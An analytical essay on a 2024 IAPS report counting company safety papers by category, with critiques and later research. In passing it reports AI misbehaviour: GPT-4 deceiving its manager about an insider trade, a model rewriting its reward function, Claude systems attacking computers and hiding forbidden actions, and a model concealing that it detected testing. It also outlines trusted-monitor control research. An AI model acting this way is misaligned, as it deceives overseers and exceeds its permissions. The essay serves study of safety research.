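# The IAPS 2024 report on technical safety research at AI companies

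## What the report asked and how it gathered its papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, surveys the safety research that three leading AI developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. The authors collected 80 papers and sorted them into eleven categories of safety research. They also analyzed what a company gains in reputation, regulation and usefulness from each kind of work. They added this incentives analysis partly because companies have reasons to keep some safety research private, and a count of papers leaves that research out.

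All three authors worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney as a research assistant, Guest as a research analyst and Williams as acting co-director. IAPS is a nonpartisan think tank. Its launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, gives its mission as reducing the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. It answers to the board of its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, a Californian non-profit. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations, so no AI company paid for the report. Its income comes from individual donors and philanthropic bodies, including Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 for the institute's salaries and running costs, and a further $828,049 followed in April 2024, also on its recommendation.

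Delaney and colleagues wrote the report for people who fund safety research outside the companies. A government or foundation that ignores what the companies will do anyway may pay for duplicate work. It is also hard to predict which approaches will succeed, so outside funders might do more good by spreading the risk, as an investor does with a portfolio, and backing approaches that differ from the companies' own. Both concerns depend on what the companies will do in the future. Past papers are only indirect evidence of that, so the report also analyzed the companies' incentives to help forecast it.

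The authors did not think the map was enough to identify a good grant. A funder would also have to judge how promising an approach is, whether it has other benefits, whether it could do harm, and which institutions are well placed to pursue it. They planned to address these questions in later work.

### What counts as safe AI development

The report covers safe AI development. By this Delaney and colleagues mean developing AI in such a way that the finished systems probably won't cause "large-scale" harm, whether through misuse or by accident. Misuse means using a system to cause harm, such as by designing a biological weapon, while an accident is harm that nobody intended. This scope is wider than alignment, which usually refers to making AI systems act as their developers intend. For example, a model could act as its developer intended and still give dangerous help to a malicious user.

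Whether the report includes a paper often depends on the words "large-scale". For example, Google DeepMind researchers have worked on removing individuals' personal data from trained models. The report leaves that work out because it mainly concerns privacy, but includes research on removing information about bioweapons from models. It likewise includes tests for dangerous capabilities, but not the many papers that test models for stereotypes, hate speech or leaks of private information.

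The word "developing" narrows the scope further. Delaney and colleagues name three neighbouring kinds of research that they do not cover:

- fixes after deployment, meaning ways to reduce the risks of a system that is already in use;
- technical AI governance, meaning technical tools that support rules and oversight, such as measures that make a high-risk model harder to steal;
- systemic AI safety, meaning work on the setting in which AI operates, such as using AI to strengthen computer networks against AI-enabled attacks.

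These exclusions are based on the subject of the research and are not a judgment of its value. A company could put a great deal of effort into protecting its models from theft without raising its paper count in the report.

The report accepts that no clear line separates safety research from research on making AI more capable, so its authors had to use their judgement on individual papers. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots far more helpful.

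### The eleven categories

The authors chose their categories before counting papers. They reviewed existing research agendas and taxonomies, consulted several experts, and merged what they found into eleven groups. Their seven main sources include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues; *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues; a 2022 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, the institute's funder; and two long surveys of the field from 2024. The table follows the report's order, from the category with the most papers to those with none.

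| Category | What the research tries to do |
| --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models from human preferences, including in cases where people struggle to judge the output |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand |
| Robustness | Improve a system's worst-case performance, including on unusual inputs |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a system has dangerous capabilities, to inform decisions on training and release |
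| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether and how AI systems seek power, and how to inhibit this |
| Honest AI | Ensure that systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | Build AI that is safe by construction, for example with formal proofs, instead of testing it afterwards |
| Unlearning | Make a model deliberately worse at selected dangerous tasks |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models that show a bad trait, such as deception, in order to study it |
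| Multi-agent safety | Understand and reduce risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Make models less dangerous even if they are inclined to act against their developer's intentions |

Taking the eleven categories from the wider field made it possible to see that two of them contained no company papers, which categories based on the companies' own papers could not have shown. The drawback is that any line of work the earlier taxonomies did not single out had to go into the closest category.

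The report also acknowledges in several places that its categories overlap. Almost any alignment work might make a system less likely to seek power, so the power-seeking category includes only research that addresses this tendency directly. Interpretability could help show whether a model is honest, but it has its own category because researchers usually discuss it separately. Yet the report places representation engineering, which analyses and alters a model's internal representations, under honest AI. An experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function is listed under power-seeking, with a note that it overlaps with model organisms. Someone else using the same eleven definitions could reasonably have classified some of this research differently.

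### Finding the papers

A paper had to meet three criteria. First, it had to be strongly associated with one of the three companies, meaning that the company had published it on its website or the first author had listed the company as an affiliation. Second, it had to date from the 31 months between January 2022 and July 2024, a window IAPS chose to get a large sample that was still current. Third, it had to be relevant to safe AI development, which IAPS judged from the title and abstract, reading further when in doubt.

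The report covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as arguably the leading developers, based on measures such as the largest publicly known training runs and the quality of their chatbots. It acknowledges that Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google would qualify on some of the same measures. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in April 2023. The report counts DeepMind's papers but not Google Brain's before that month, and the merged company's papers from then on.

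The authors collected papers in two ways. They went through the posts on the three companies' websites by hand, looking for links to research that met the criteria. They also used a program to search arXiv, the server where machine-learning researchers post most of their papers, often before any journal or conference accepts them. The program gathered papers from the relevant period whose titles contained certain safety-related terms and whose first author listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. The authors then reviewed these results by hand. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) took its Anthropic and OpenAI website papers from the website part of this collection.

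Both searches could miss a relevant paper if its title lacked the chosen terms and the company's website did not link to it. *Melting Pot 2.0*, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, is the report's example of a title that a keyword search would miss. Zach Stein-Perlman shared the report on the forum LessWrong in his post *IAPS* (2024). In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, listed papers from his field that the dataset lacked. Delaney replied that most of them had appeared in neither search. He called this a limitation of the method but declined to add the papers, because correcting the data for only one company would have made the comparison with the others inconsistent.

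The same exchange clarified what counted as a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes informal progress notes called *Circuits Updates*, and the dataset includes them because Anthropic's website links to them as papers. Conmy pointed out that the dataset left out blog posts by his own team that he thought were of a comparable standard. Delaney answered that he preferred to defer to each company's own labels. This spares the authors from judging difficult cases themselves, but a company with a looser definition of a paper gets a higher count for similar work.

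The authors put the list of papers and their categories in a public spreadsheet and the code on GitHub. The report's method section does not give the number of papers each route produced or the number the authors then rejected. Another commenter under Stein-Perlman's post asked for a flow diagram of these steps, of the kind common in reviews of scientific literature.

### Sorting them

The authors put each paper into exactly one category, choosing the best fit when it was relevant to several. They also used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as a check, and changed some of their decisions as a result. The order of these steps is a little unclear. The report describes people sorting the papers and the model checking them, but Delaney's comments on LessWrong describe the authors reviewing categories that GPT-4o had assigned. In both accounts, people made the final choice.

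*Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, shows how this worked and qualified easily. It lists its first author, Zachary Kenton, under DeepMind, which announced the work on its website in August 2022 with a link to the paper. The paper may have been found through that link, since its title has no obvious safety term for a keyword search to find. Its abstract is clearly relevant, because it begins with the use of causal models to analyse the safety of machine-learning systems.

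Choosing a category for the paper was harder. It concerns causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what an agent knows, decides and gains. Researchers can use them to work out an agent's incentives before training it, but a diagram is misleading if it misidentifies which part of a system is the agent. The announcement, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), proposes counting a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour once its actions had different effects.

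In the example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right and ice on the floor that may make it slip the wrong way. If an experimenter changes how slippery the floor is, or where the cheese tends to be, the mouse changes which way it goes. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt. One algorithm makes changes like these and builds a graph of which variables respond to which. Another uses the graph to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals.

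Conmy found that the project's file of automated labels gave "Discovering Agents" two labels, one of them mechanistic interpretability, and said this was a mistake. Delaney explained that the file was not final and that the report's authors had put the paper under safety by design. They had also moved a paper on prover-verifier games from interpretability to enhancing human feedback. Safety by design is the better category for "Discovering Agents", because the paper's method depends on changing a system's circumstances and watching how it responds, without translating the inside of a neural network into human concepts. The report groups the paper with agent foundations, which tries to make ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically precise and which the report treats as a branch of safety by design.

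Even so, "Discovering Agents" fits loosely under safety by design, because it gives researchers a way to model AI systems and does not propose a safer way to build them. It is one of only two papers in that category, so classifying it elsewhere would have left just one.

### The correction

IAPS released the first version of the report, which covered 61 papers, on 12 September 2024. The authors finalised a corrected version with 80 papers on 25 September. A fault in their code had wrongly excluded relevant arXiv papers, including the only one in a category that had first appeared empty. They apologise for the error in the report's footnotes and refer readers to the project's GitHub repository for the technical details.

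The first version remains on arXiv as an archival record. Some stored copies of IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* page also still show the old summary, which lists 61 papers in eight categories and three more categories with none. The corrected summary lists 80 papers in nine categories and two more categories with none.

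## What the count of 80 papers shows

Delaney and colleagues put 31 of the 80 papers, or 39%, under enhancing human feedback. They put another 19 under mechanistic interpretability, ten under robustness and nine under safety evaluations. These four categories account for 69 papers, or 86% of the total. The other eleven papers fall under five of the remaining seven categories, and the last two categories have none.

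| Category | Corrected version | Share of 80 | First version | Share of 61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | 21 | 34% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | 17 | 28% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | 8 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 7 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | 3 | 5% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | 2 | 3% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | 2 | 3% |
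| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | 0 | 0% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The correction added 19 papers, so the first version was missing nearly a quarter of the final dataset. Ten of the 19 were in the human feedback category, which increased its lead over interpretability from four papers to twelve. Unlearning went from no papers to two. The concentration barely changed, since the same four categories held 53 of the 61 papers (87%) in the first version.

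This stability is only partly reassuring. The arXiv search was designed to find the restored papers, but faulty code dropped them. Relevant papers that neither search could find would be missing from both versions, and they could be spread across the categories quite differently.

### What the large categories contain

Human feedback is the largest category and probably the most mixed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which becomes harder as models take on work that their raters do not fully understand. This is known as the scalable oversight problem. Some research in the category tries to address it by having AI do part of the judging. In constitutional AI, for instance, a model checks outputs against a fixed set of written principles. Other researchers have used a weak model to evaluate a much stronger one, to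 prepare for a time when people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Two further ideas are more speculative. In debate, two copies of an AI system argue and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge decides between them. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a person assisted by many copies of a trusted model, trains a new model to imitate that team, and repeats the process with the new model.

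The count includes all of this work in a single figure of 31 papers, so a paper on making today's chatbots more helpful counts the same as one on supervising superhuman systems. The 39% is therefore a poor measure of how much effort the companies put into the harder problem.

The other large categories are interpretability, robustness and safety evaluations. Delaney and colleagues illustrate interpretability with work by Templeton and colleagues, who located "features" inside a medium-sized language model that corresponded to concepts such as deception and unsafe code. Turning some of these features up or down changed the model's behaviour, though Templeton's team acknowledged that the safety benefit was so far only plausible. Robustness includes adversarial training, in which researchers generate inputs meant to make a model fail and then train it on them. Safety evaluations include tests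 of whether a model could help design a biological weapon or copy itself to a new server.

### The split by company

A chart in the report shows the split between the three companies. The text compares them only on interpretability, where Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 papers counted in the first version, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced the other five. The correction raised the category's total to 19. If no papers were moved out of the category, Anthropic produced 12 to 14 of the 19, or 63% to 74%.

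The totals are an imperfect picture of the industry because some categories depend largely on one company. Anthropic produced most of the work in the second-largest category, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this emphasis may come from the company's particular values and history. The small categories also depend on single companies. The report credits Anthropic researchers with pioneering model organisms of misalignment, and the recent unlearning publications it cites are from DeepMind.

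### Conmy's missing papers

Arthur Conmy, the DeepMind interpretability researcher who commented under Stein-Perlman's post, made the most specific criticism of the count. He estimated that the dataset missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period, and listed five that were missing. He considered three of them straightforward cases. He included the other two by deliberately using a wide definition of interpretability, because he thought the report had used a very wide one for human feedback. He described the human feedback category as covering more or less any paper on post-training (the adjustments developers make after a model's initial training) that mentioned aligning something. He left out further papers by researchers who mostly gave Google Research as their affiliation.

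*The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, is one of the straightforward cases. They disabled individual attention layers in a language model, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and found that a different layer would compensate for the loss. They also found that some late layers lower the probability of the model's most likely next word. All five authors worked at Google DeepMind, the paper appeared within the 31-month window, and its subject is how a model computes its answers, so it seems to meet every criterion. But its full title refers to "emergent self-repair in language model computations", which contains no obvious safety term for a search to match.

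Delaney's wish to treat the companies consistently is a fair reason for not correcting the dataset by hand, but it doesn't make the comparison between them fair, because the same procedure can miss more of one company's work than another's. The website search finds even the informal notes of Anthropic's interpretability team, whereas a DeepMind paper with an unhelpful title is included only if DeepMind's website links to it. Conmy checked the field he knew at his own company, and nobody in the discussion reported a similar check for Anthropic or OpenAI.

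Adding his five papers would raise interpretability from 19 of 80 papers (24%) to 24 of 85 (28%), and it would remain the second-largest category. Human feedback would fall from 39% to 36%, and the four largest categories would account for 87% of the papers. Also adding the two DeepMind blog posts that Conmy thought comparable to Anthropic's notes, a progress update and a post on how models recall facts, would bring interpretability to 26 of 87 (30%).

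Even with the five additions, interpretability would come first only if at least eight of the 31 human feedback papers were also removed. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Conmy complained that the human feedback category is too broad, though he did not say how many of its papers he would remove. It is therefore clearer that the two categories together dominate the count than that human feedback ranks first.

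Including the five missing papers would lower Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers from between 63% and 74% to between 50% and 58%. Their absence therefore matters more for judging which company does the most interpretability research than for judging whether interpretability is a popular subject.

### Why the small categories are fragile

Five more papers would hardly affect a category with 19, but would greatly change most of the others. Model organisms of misalignment has one paper, and three more would move it from ninth place to fifth, ahead of power-seeking and honest AI. Safety by design has two, so two more would double it. Errors of this size are quite possible, since the search is known to have missed several papers in a single field at a single company.

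Sorting decisions matter just as much when the counts are this small. Moving the paper on reward rewriting from power-seeking to model organisms would leave two papers in each category. Differences among the bottom seven categories are too small to support any ranking, so a funder should treat them all as "few or none found".

The authors knew that their count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was too low. DeepMind researchers had developed the Melting Pot tests of cooperation, and other DeepMind employees had contributed to a review of cooperation in multi-agent learning and to research on social norms among agents. DeepMind also had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team. According to the report, the dataset missed this work because some papers had a first author from outside DeepMind, some weren't linked from DeepMind's website, and some had titles without the search terms.

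A better search would not have settled how to count this work, because the category covers only research on dangers and the multi-agent team did not describe its research in terms of safety or large-scale risk. A study of how agents learn to share resources might help prevent harmful conflicts between AI systems years later, or it might just be a study of cooperation. Delaney and colleagues thought some of the team's work was probably relevant, and they said the count of zero understates what the companies were doing.

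The zero for controlling untrusted AIs has a different explanation. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that was explicitly presented as control research, so the zero is weak evidence that companies were avoiding the field. That paper, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, did not come from the three companies. One of its protocols uses a weaker, trusted model to screen code written by a stronger model for hidden vulnerabilities. Delaney and colleagues note that this is technically similar to older work in which models help people evaluate other models, which belongs under human feedback. Some of the companies' research may therefore have been useful for control before the name was common.

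### Unpublished and informal work

Even a perfect search of public papers would miss research the companies did not publish, which Delaney and colleagues call potentially a significant limitation. Companies may withhold safety research because it can also make models more capable, so publishing it may help competitors, or because some results could have national security implications if foreign governments read them. Researchers may also not want to spend time writing a paper.

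According to the report, robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because publishing a new way to defend a model may show attackers what they have to defeat. Publishing interpretability research carries less of this risk. The count therefore probably exaggerates the gap in effort between robustness (10 papers) and interpretability (19 papers).

Publication habits can also change during the period of a count, so a company's number of papers could fall even if it does as much research as before. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public generative AI research declined generally between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall at DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may have been publishing less for competitive reasons, and add that its shift from pure research towards the Gemini product probably contributed.

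Comparisons between companies are also difficult because companies may differ in what they call a paper. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a later count using different data, has the same problem. It advises readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two companies, because listing something in an index of papers is not the same as putting a blog post on a company's front page.

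One commenter, writing as cdt, asked for a flow diagram of the kind recommended in ROSES, a reporting standard for evidence reviews. Such a diagram would make these problems easier to judge because readers could tell failures of searching from disagreements about relevance. It would not reveal papers that both searches missed, which probably include *The Hydra Effect*.

### Counting papers and judging them

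Every paper in the dataset has the same weight, so a minor refinement of a training method counts as much as a discovery that changes the whole field. Stein-Perlman, who liked the report enough to share it, called counting papers crude for this reason, and said it can also miss valuable research that is never written up as a paper. He was interested in measuring the value of each company's safety publications, and thought the best existing method was to count the papers and perhaps ask some friends for their impressions.

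Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, draws partly on the IAPS spreadsheet, and Delaney and Guest helped him find some of the papers. The list is more selective, focuses on existential risk, and includes research that companies released in other forms. He planned to have safety researchers score the items so that he could compare the companies on output adjusted for quality, but he gave this up, largely because he expected to struggle to find people to score them.

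Even his unscored list has serious gaps by his own account. He mostly ignored collaborations between companies and outside researchers, an omission he called "pretty bad", and he called the spreadsheet unreliable. He also thought a small company deserves more credit than a large one for the same amount of research, but found company size too hard to measure. The IAPS count does not adjust for size either.

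The count does not measure quality, which mattered when readers tried to use it to settle a larger argument. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another commenter under Stein-Perlman's post, took it as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the leading companies. Stein-Perlman asked how it could show that. Cirstea answered that the total, which he gave as 90, seemed tiny compared with everything posted to arXiv in the same period. He said he would not be surprised if there were more than 90 outside papers on unlearning alone.

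Ryan Greenblatt, lead author of the control paper, objected to counting papers as a method but had some sympathy for the conclusion. He thought research outside the companies seemed competitive with research inside them and had probably produced more safety progress in total. Lukas Finnveden asked whether this could be true even if the companies did far more safety research than everyone else, provided they advanced AI capabilities by even more. Greenblatt replied that he meant only research intended to improve safety, or close to it, weighted by quality. He gave no figures to support this judgement.

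Cirstea may well have been right about the volume of outside research, but the IAPS dataset cannot confirm it, because it contains no outside papers and its rules exclude many papers that a looser search would include. Comparison is especially difficult for unlearning, which first gained attention through privacy law, because the report leaves out papers on deleting personal data. A count of 90 outside unlearning papers would not be comparable with the report's count unless it also excluded those papers.

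Counts that include researchers outside the companies give mixed results. Strauss and colleagues, using a broader definition of safety, found 795 papers with authors at six American universities and 383 with authors at five companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to safety progress, and a few famous papers can dominate the totals. One OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which seems to be missing from the data, had about 13,000 citations. All the OpenAI papers in the data, on safety and other topics, had fewer than 18,000 combined.

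## Whether commercial incentives explain the pattern

Human feedback, interpretability, robustness and safety evaluations account for 86% of the companies' papers. This may be because research in these categories helps the companies sell their products. Delaney and colleagues analyze incentives in enough detail to test this idea.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* considers three incentives for each category of research. The first is reputation. A company known for safety may attract better staff and more customers, and its reputation will suffer if its model contributes to a disaster. The second is regulation, because safety research can help a company comply with the law. This includes laws on other subjects. For instance, rules that require companies to explain an AI system's decisions could lead to tools that also help prevent accidents. The third is usefulness, because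 some safety research also improves the product.

The report discusses each incentive in a few sentences per category, without scoring the incentives or weighing them against each other, so it can be hard to see how they lead to its forecasts. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post, *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, raised this problem about research on controlling untrusted AIs. The commenter asked why a category with no papers and seemingly few incentives was not listed among those likely to progress slowly without outside help. According to the report, control research has little publicity value and adds to usefulness only by letting companies deploy models they cannot trust, and the report identifies no regulation that calls for it. The report still predicts that companies will do more control research if outsiders show that it works, on the grounds that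 it does not conflict with their interests. This is a weak basis for a forecast, since companies can easily neglect research even when it doesn't conflict with their interests.

The IAPS report deliberately leaves company values out of its analysis. The founders of all three companies gave reducing large-scale AI risks as an important motive, so employees or leaders might support more safety research than profit alone would justify. But it is unclear which categories these values would favour, and the companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow. The omission limits what the analysis can show, since even when a category has strong commercial incentives and many papers, the papers may exist because researchers thought the work was important.

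### Research that helps the product

Research on human feedback fits the commercial explanation best. A model that has only learned to predict the next word may just continue a user's text, whereas a model trained on human preferences is more likely to do what the user asked. The same training makes offensive answers less likely, which protects the company's reputation, and reduces outputs that the law may prohibit, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. All three incentives favour this research, and its benefits come quickly.

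These benefits come from methods that already work. Debate and iterated distillation and amplification are too undeveloped to improve current products, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were closer to use. If commercial incentives explain the category's 31 papers, most of them should be about methods that companies could use soon. The total alone doesn't show whether they are, but anyone could check this in the public spreadsheet.

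Robustness research also fits the commercial explanation. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, an alter ego called "Sydney" threatened users, which hurt the company's reputation. Regulators may demand strong evidence of reliability before they allow AI in surgical robots or driverless cars, and customers in such fields will not buy a system that fails on unusual inputs. However, a system that handles a wider range of inputs cautiously may have lower peak performance. The IAPS report argues that this trade-off would often be worthwhile, and that robustness is key to selling AI more widely.

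Regulation is the main incentive for companies to research safety evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose AI systems, and President Biden's 2023 executive order told companies to share the results of safety tests on their most advanced systems with the US government. Companies may prefer to develop such tests themselves to influence what regulators ask for. Evaluation research can also improve products, because testers often have to make a model better at a task, for example by giving it software for browsing the internet, before they can tell how dangerous it might become.

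The same incentives can make the research worse. A company that fails its own test may damage its reputation, so it has a reason to design a test that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. Paying outside evaluators is only a partial solution, since companies may prefer to hire lenient ones. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggested that governments and philanthropists might support evaluation research even if companies already publish a lot of it.

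### Interpretability and Anthropic's history

The commercial case for interpretability is less direct. Most customers will not notice progress in it, though impressive papers may help a company recruit technical staff. Understanding models better could make it easier to design good ones, but nobody knows which improvements will follow.

Regulation could either encourage or discourage companies from doing interpretability research. Several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable in some settings. If those rules are coming anyway, a company that understands its models has an advantage over its competitors. But a government can't sensibly require what is technically impossible, so progress in interpretability might also bring burdensome rules sooner. For example, regulators might want driverless cars to ignore the demographic details of pedestrians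 when planning for a crash, and a company could demonstrate compliance only if it could look inside the system.

The other explanation that Delaney and colleagues offer is Anthropic's particular values and history. They base it on the company having produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers counted in the first version of the report. They left that figure in the corrected text under a heading that gives 19 papers, but Anthropic produced most of the papers on either count. The explanation is awkward for their incentives analysis, because they excluded company values from it and then needed them to explain the second-largest category.

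Anthropic's later account of its own research supports this explanation for the years the report covers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A company seeking quick commercial returns would be unlikely to choose such a project.

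Lindsey says the team has shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of that reasoning can now be detected only by tools that inspect the model's internal activity. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out why and explain the causes publicly.

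*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is an example of this nearer-term research. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

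Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

Lindsey gives safety reasons for Anthropic's change and does not mention improving products. But safety and commercial reasons are hard to separate here, because a company whose model has attacked outsiders' computers has an obvious interest in showing customers and regulators that it understands what went wrong. Interpretability therefore has a more direct commercial use in 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2024, when the companies published the papers in the count.

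### Why so few papers on honest AI?

Honest AI is the clearest exception to the commercial explanation, because two of the three incentives to research it are strong, yet the category has only three papers. Delaney and colleagues say this research would be "extremely valuable" to AI companies, even if they cared only about making their systems more useful. Customers would trust an honest system more, and could use it for medical diagnosis or financial analysis. The third incentive, regulation, is weak. China's draft AI rules of 2023 required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version dropped this requirement, probably because no system could meet it.

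The IAPS report suggests that companies might not publish research on honest AI because it makes their systems more useful and publishing it would help competitors. This is possible, but the same reasoning applies more strongly to human feedback, where usefulness is the largest benefit and the companies published 31 papers. If usefulness leads companies both to do more research and to hide it, then the theory fits a high count as well as a low one. Secrecy can explain any low count after the fact, so it needs separate evidence, such as finished products that depend on unpublished methods or reports from people with access to the companies. The incentives analysis provides no such evidence for honest AI.

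A better explanation may be that companies profit mainly from accuracy, which is different from honesty. Much of the commercial benefit that the report describes comes from reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. But a model could honestly report false beliefs or misreport true ones. Better factual knowledge would not have prevented the deception in one experiment the report cites, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulation, made a profitable trade on an insider tip, and then gave its manager an invented reason for the trade.

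Some research on honesty may also appear under interpretability or human feedback. Other methods were probably too immature to interest a company. The report mentions eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to extract information that a model has learned but that does not appear in its output, and describes current work on it as often very theoretical.

### A different gap in the same companies' research

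Strauss and colleagues also blame commercial incentives for gaps in company research, but they find a different gap. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Some of the papers came from the IAPS dataset, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Their main complaint is that companies study models in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use them. They searched titles and abstracts for words associated with medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation, copyright and other high-stakes subjects. After adjusting for each institution's share of the authors, the search matched about 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Most of the generative AI papers have nothing to do with safety. This gap could not have shown up in the IAPS report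 because it lies mostly outside the report's scope.

In this account, companies avoid research that might reduce sales, attract regulators or provide evidence for lawsuits. Delaney and colleagues mostly discuss how incentives attract companies to a subject, though they argue that incentives deter research on model organisms of misalignment. Both effects may be real, but together they make the commercial explanation hard to test. For example, research on medical AI could help a company sell to hospitals or could document its product's mistakes, so incentives could explain either a high or a low number of papers. Strauss and colleagues found nine papers on medical AI by companies.

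Comparing companies with universities is more informative. The report's keyword search found 24 company papers and 28 university papers on accuracy, which covers terms such as hallucinations and coding errors. The universities had published more than twice as many papers overall, so accuracy made up about 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities'. Misinformation made up a smaller share of the companies' output, with eight papers (0.5%) compared with 53 university papers (1.5%). The companies gave relatively more attention to faults that annoy their own customers than to harms that fall on other people, as expected under the commercial explanation. The result also fits the idea that companies want accurate models more than honest ones. But the numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

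Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, which emphasises unlikely but catastrophic future events and treats the model itself as the source of danger. They think this ideology has encouraged alignment and evaluation research at the expense of studying products in use. Here they are criticising company values, which the IAPS analysis left out, so the two studies explain similar concentrations of papers differently. Alignment research may be popular because it improves chatbots, because researchers fear catastrophe, or both.

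Universities are a problem for any explanation based only on protecting products. They don't sell chatbots, yet their share of papers on high-stakes uses is only two percentage points higher than the companies'. Strauss and colleagues argue that outsiders lack the data they need, because companies keep the records of user conversations and safety incidents. Company incentives could therefore hold back university research indirectly. This argument works poorly for model organisms of misalignment, since researchers can build them from relatively simple models without a company's records.

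### Safety papers across the field

An August 2026 census of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, allows a broader comparison. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, classified 2,328 as safety papers and sorted those into 17 subjects. The table matches some of these subjects with the IAPS categories, though only approximately.

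| IAPS category | Share of the companies' 80 papers | Closest subjects in the census | Share of the census's 2,328 papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | 39% | Alignment training; scalable oversight | 27% (621) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Interpretability | 28% (657) |
| Robustness | 13% | Adversarial robustness | 13% (298) |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Red-teaming; dangerous-capability evaluations | 15% (341) |
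| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% | Model organisms | 0.2% (5) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | Multi-agent safety | 2% (45) |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0% | Control | 0.4% (9) |

The two distributions are similar. The subjects matched to the four largest IAPS categories make up 82% of the census, close to the companies' 86%. Researchers at these conferences also wrote little about model organisms, multi-agent safety or control. If people outside the companies neglect the same subjects, the companies' incentives cannot be the whole cause of the neglect.

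Interpretability is slightly more common in the census than among the companies' papers, so commercial incentives aren't needed to explain its popularity. The companies' share exceeds the census share most in human feedback, which also has the strongest commercial incentives. This gives some support to the commercial explanation, but only for the difference of 12 percentage points, not for human feedback's whole 39% share.

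Even this difference depends on how the census labels papers. It lists 199 papers under a separate subject, safeguards, and adding those that concern training would narrow the gap. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its faults, could go under robustness instead of evaluations. Robustness would then make up 25% of the census and evaluations only 2%, and the companies would look unusually interested in evaluations. The census assigns each paper a single subject, so some papers on model organisms may be among the 34 under scheming and deception.

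The census also includes papers by the companies themselves. The search for affiliations found Google DeepMind on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most about a tenth of the total. It missed some company papers, but probably too few to affect the results for the large subjects. However, a few company papers could account for most of the five on model organisms.

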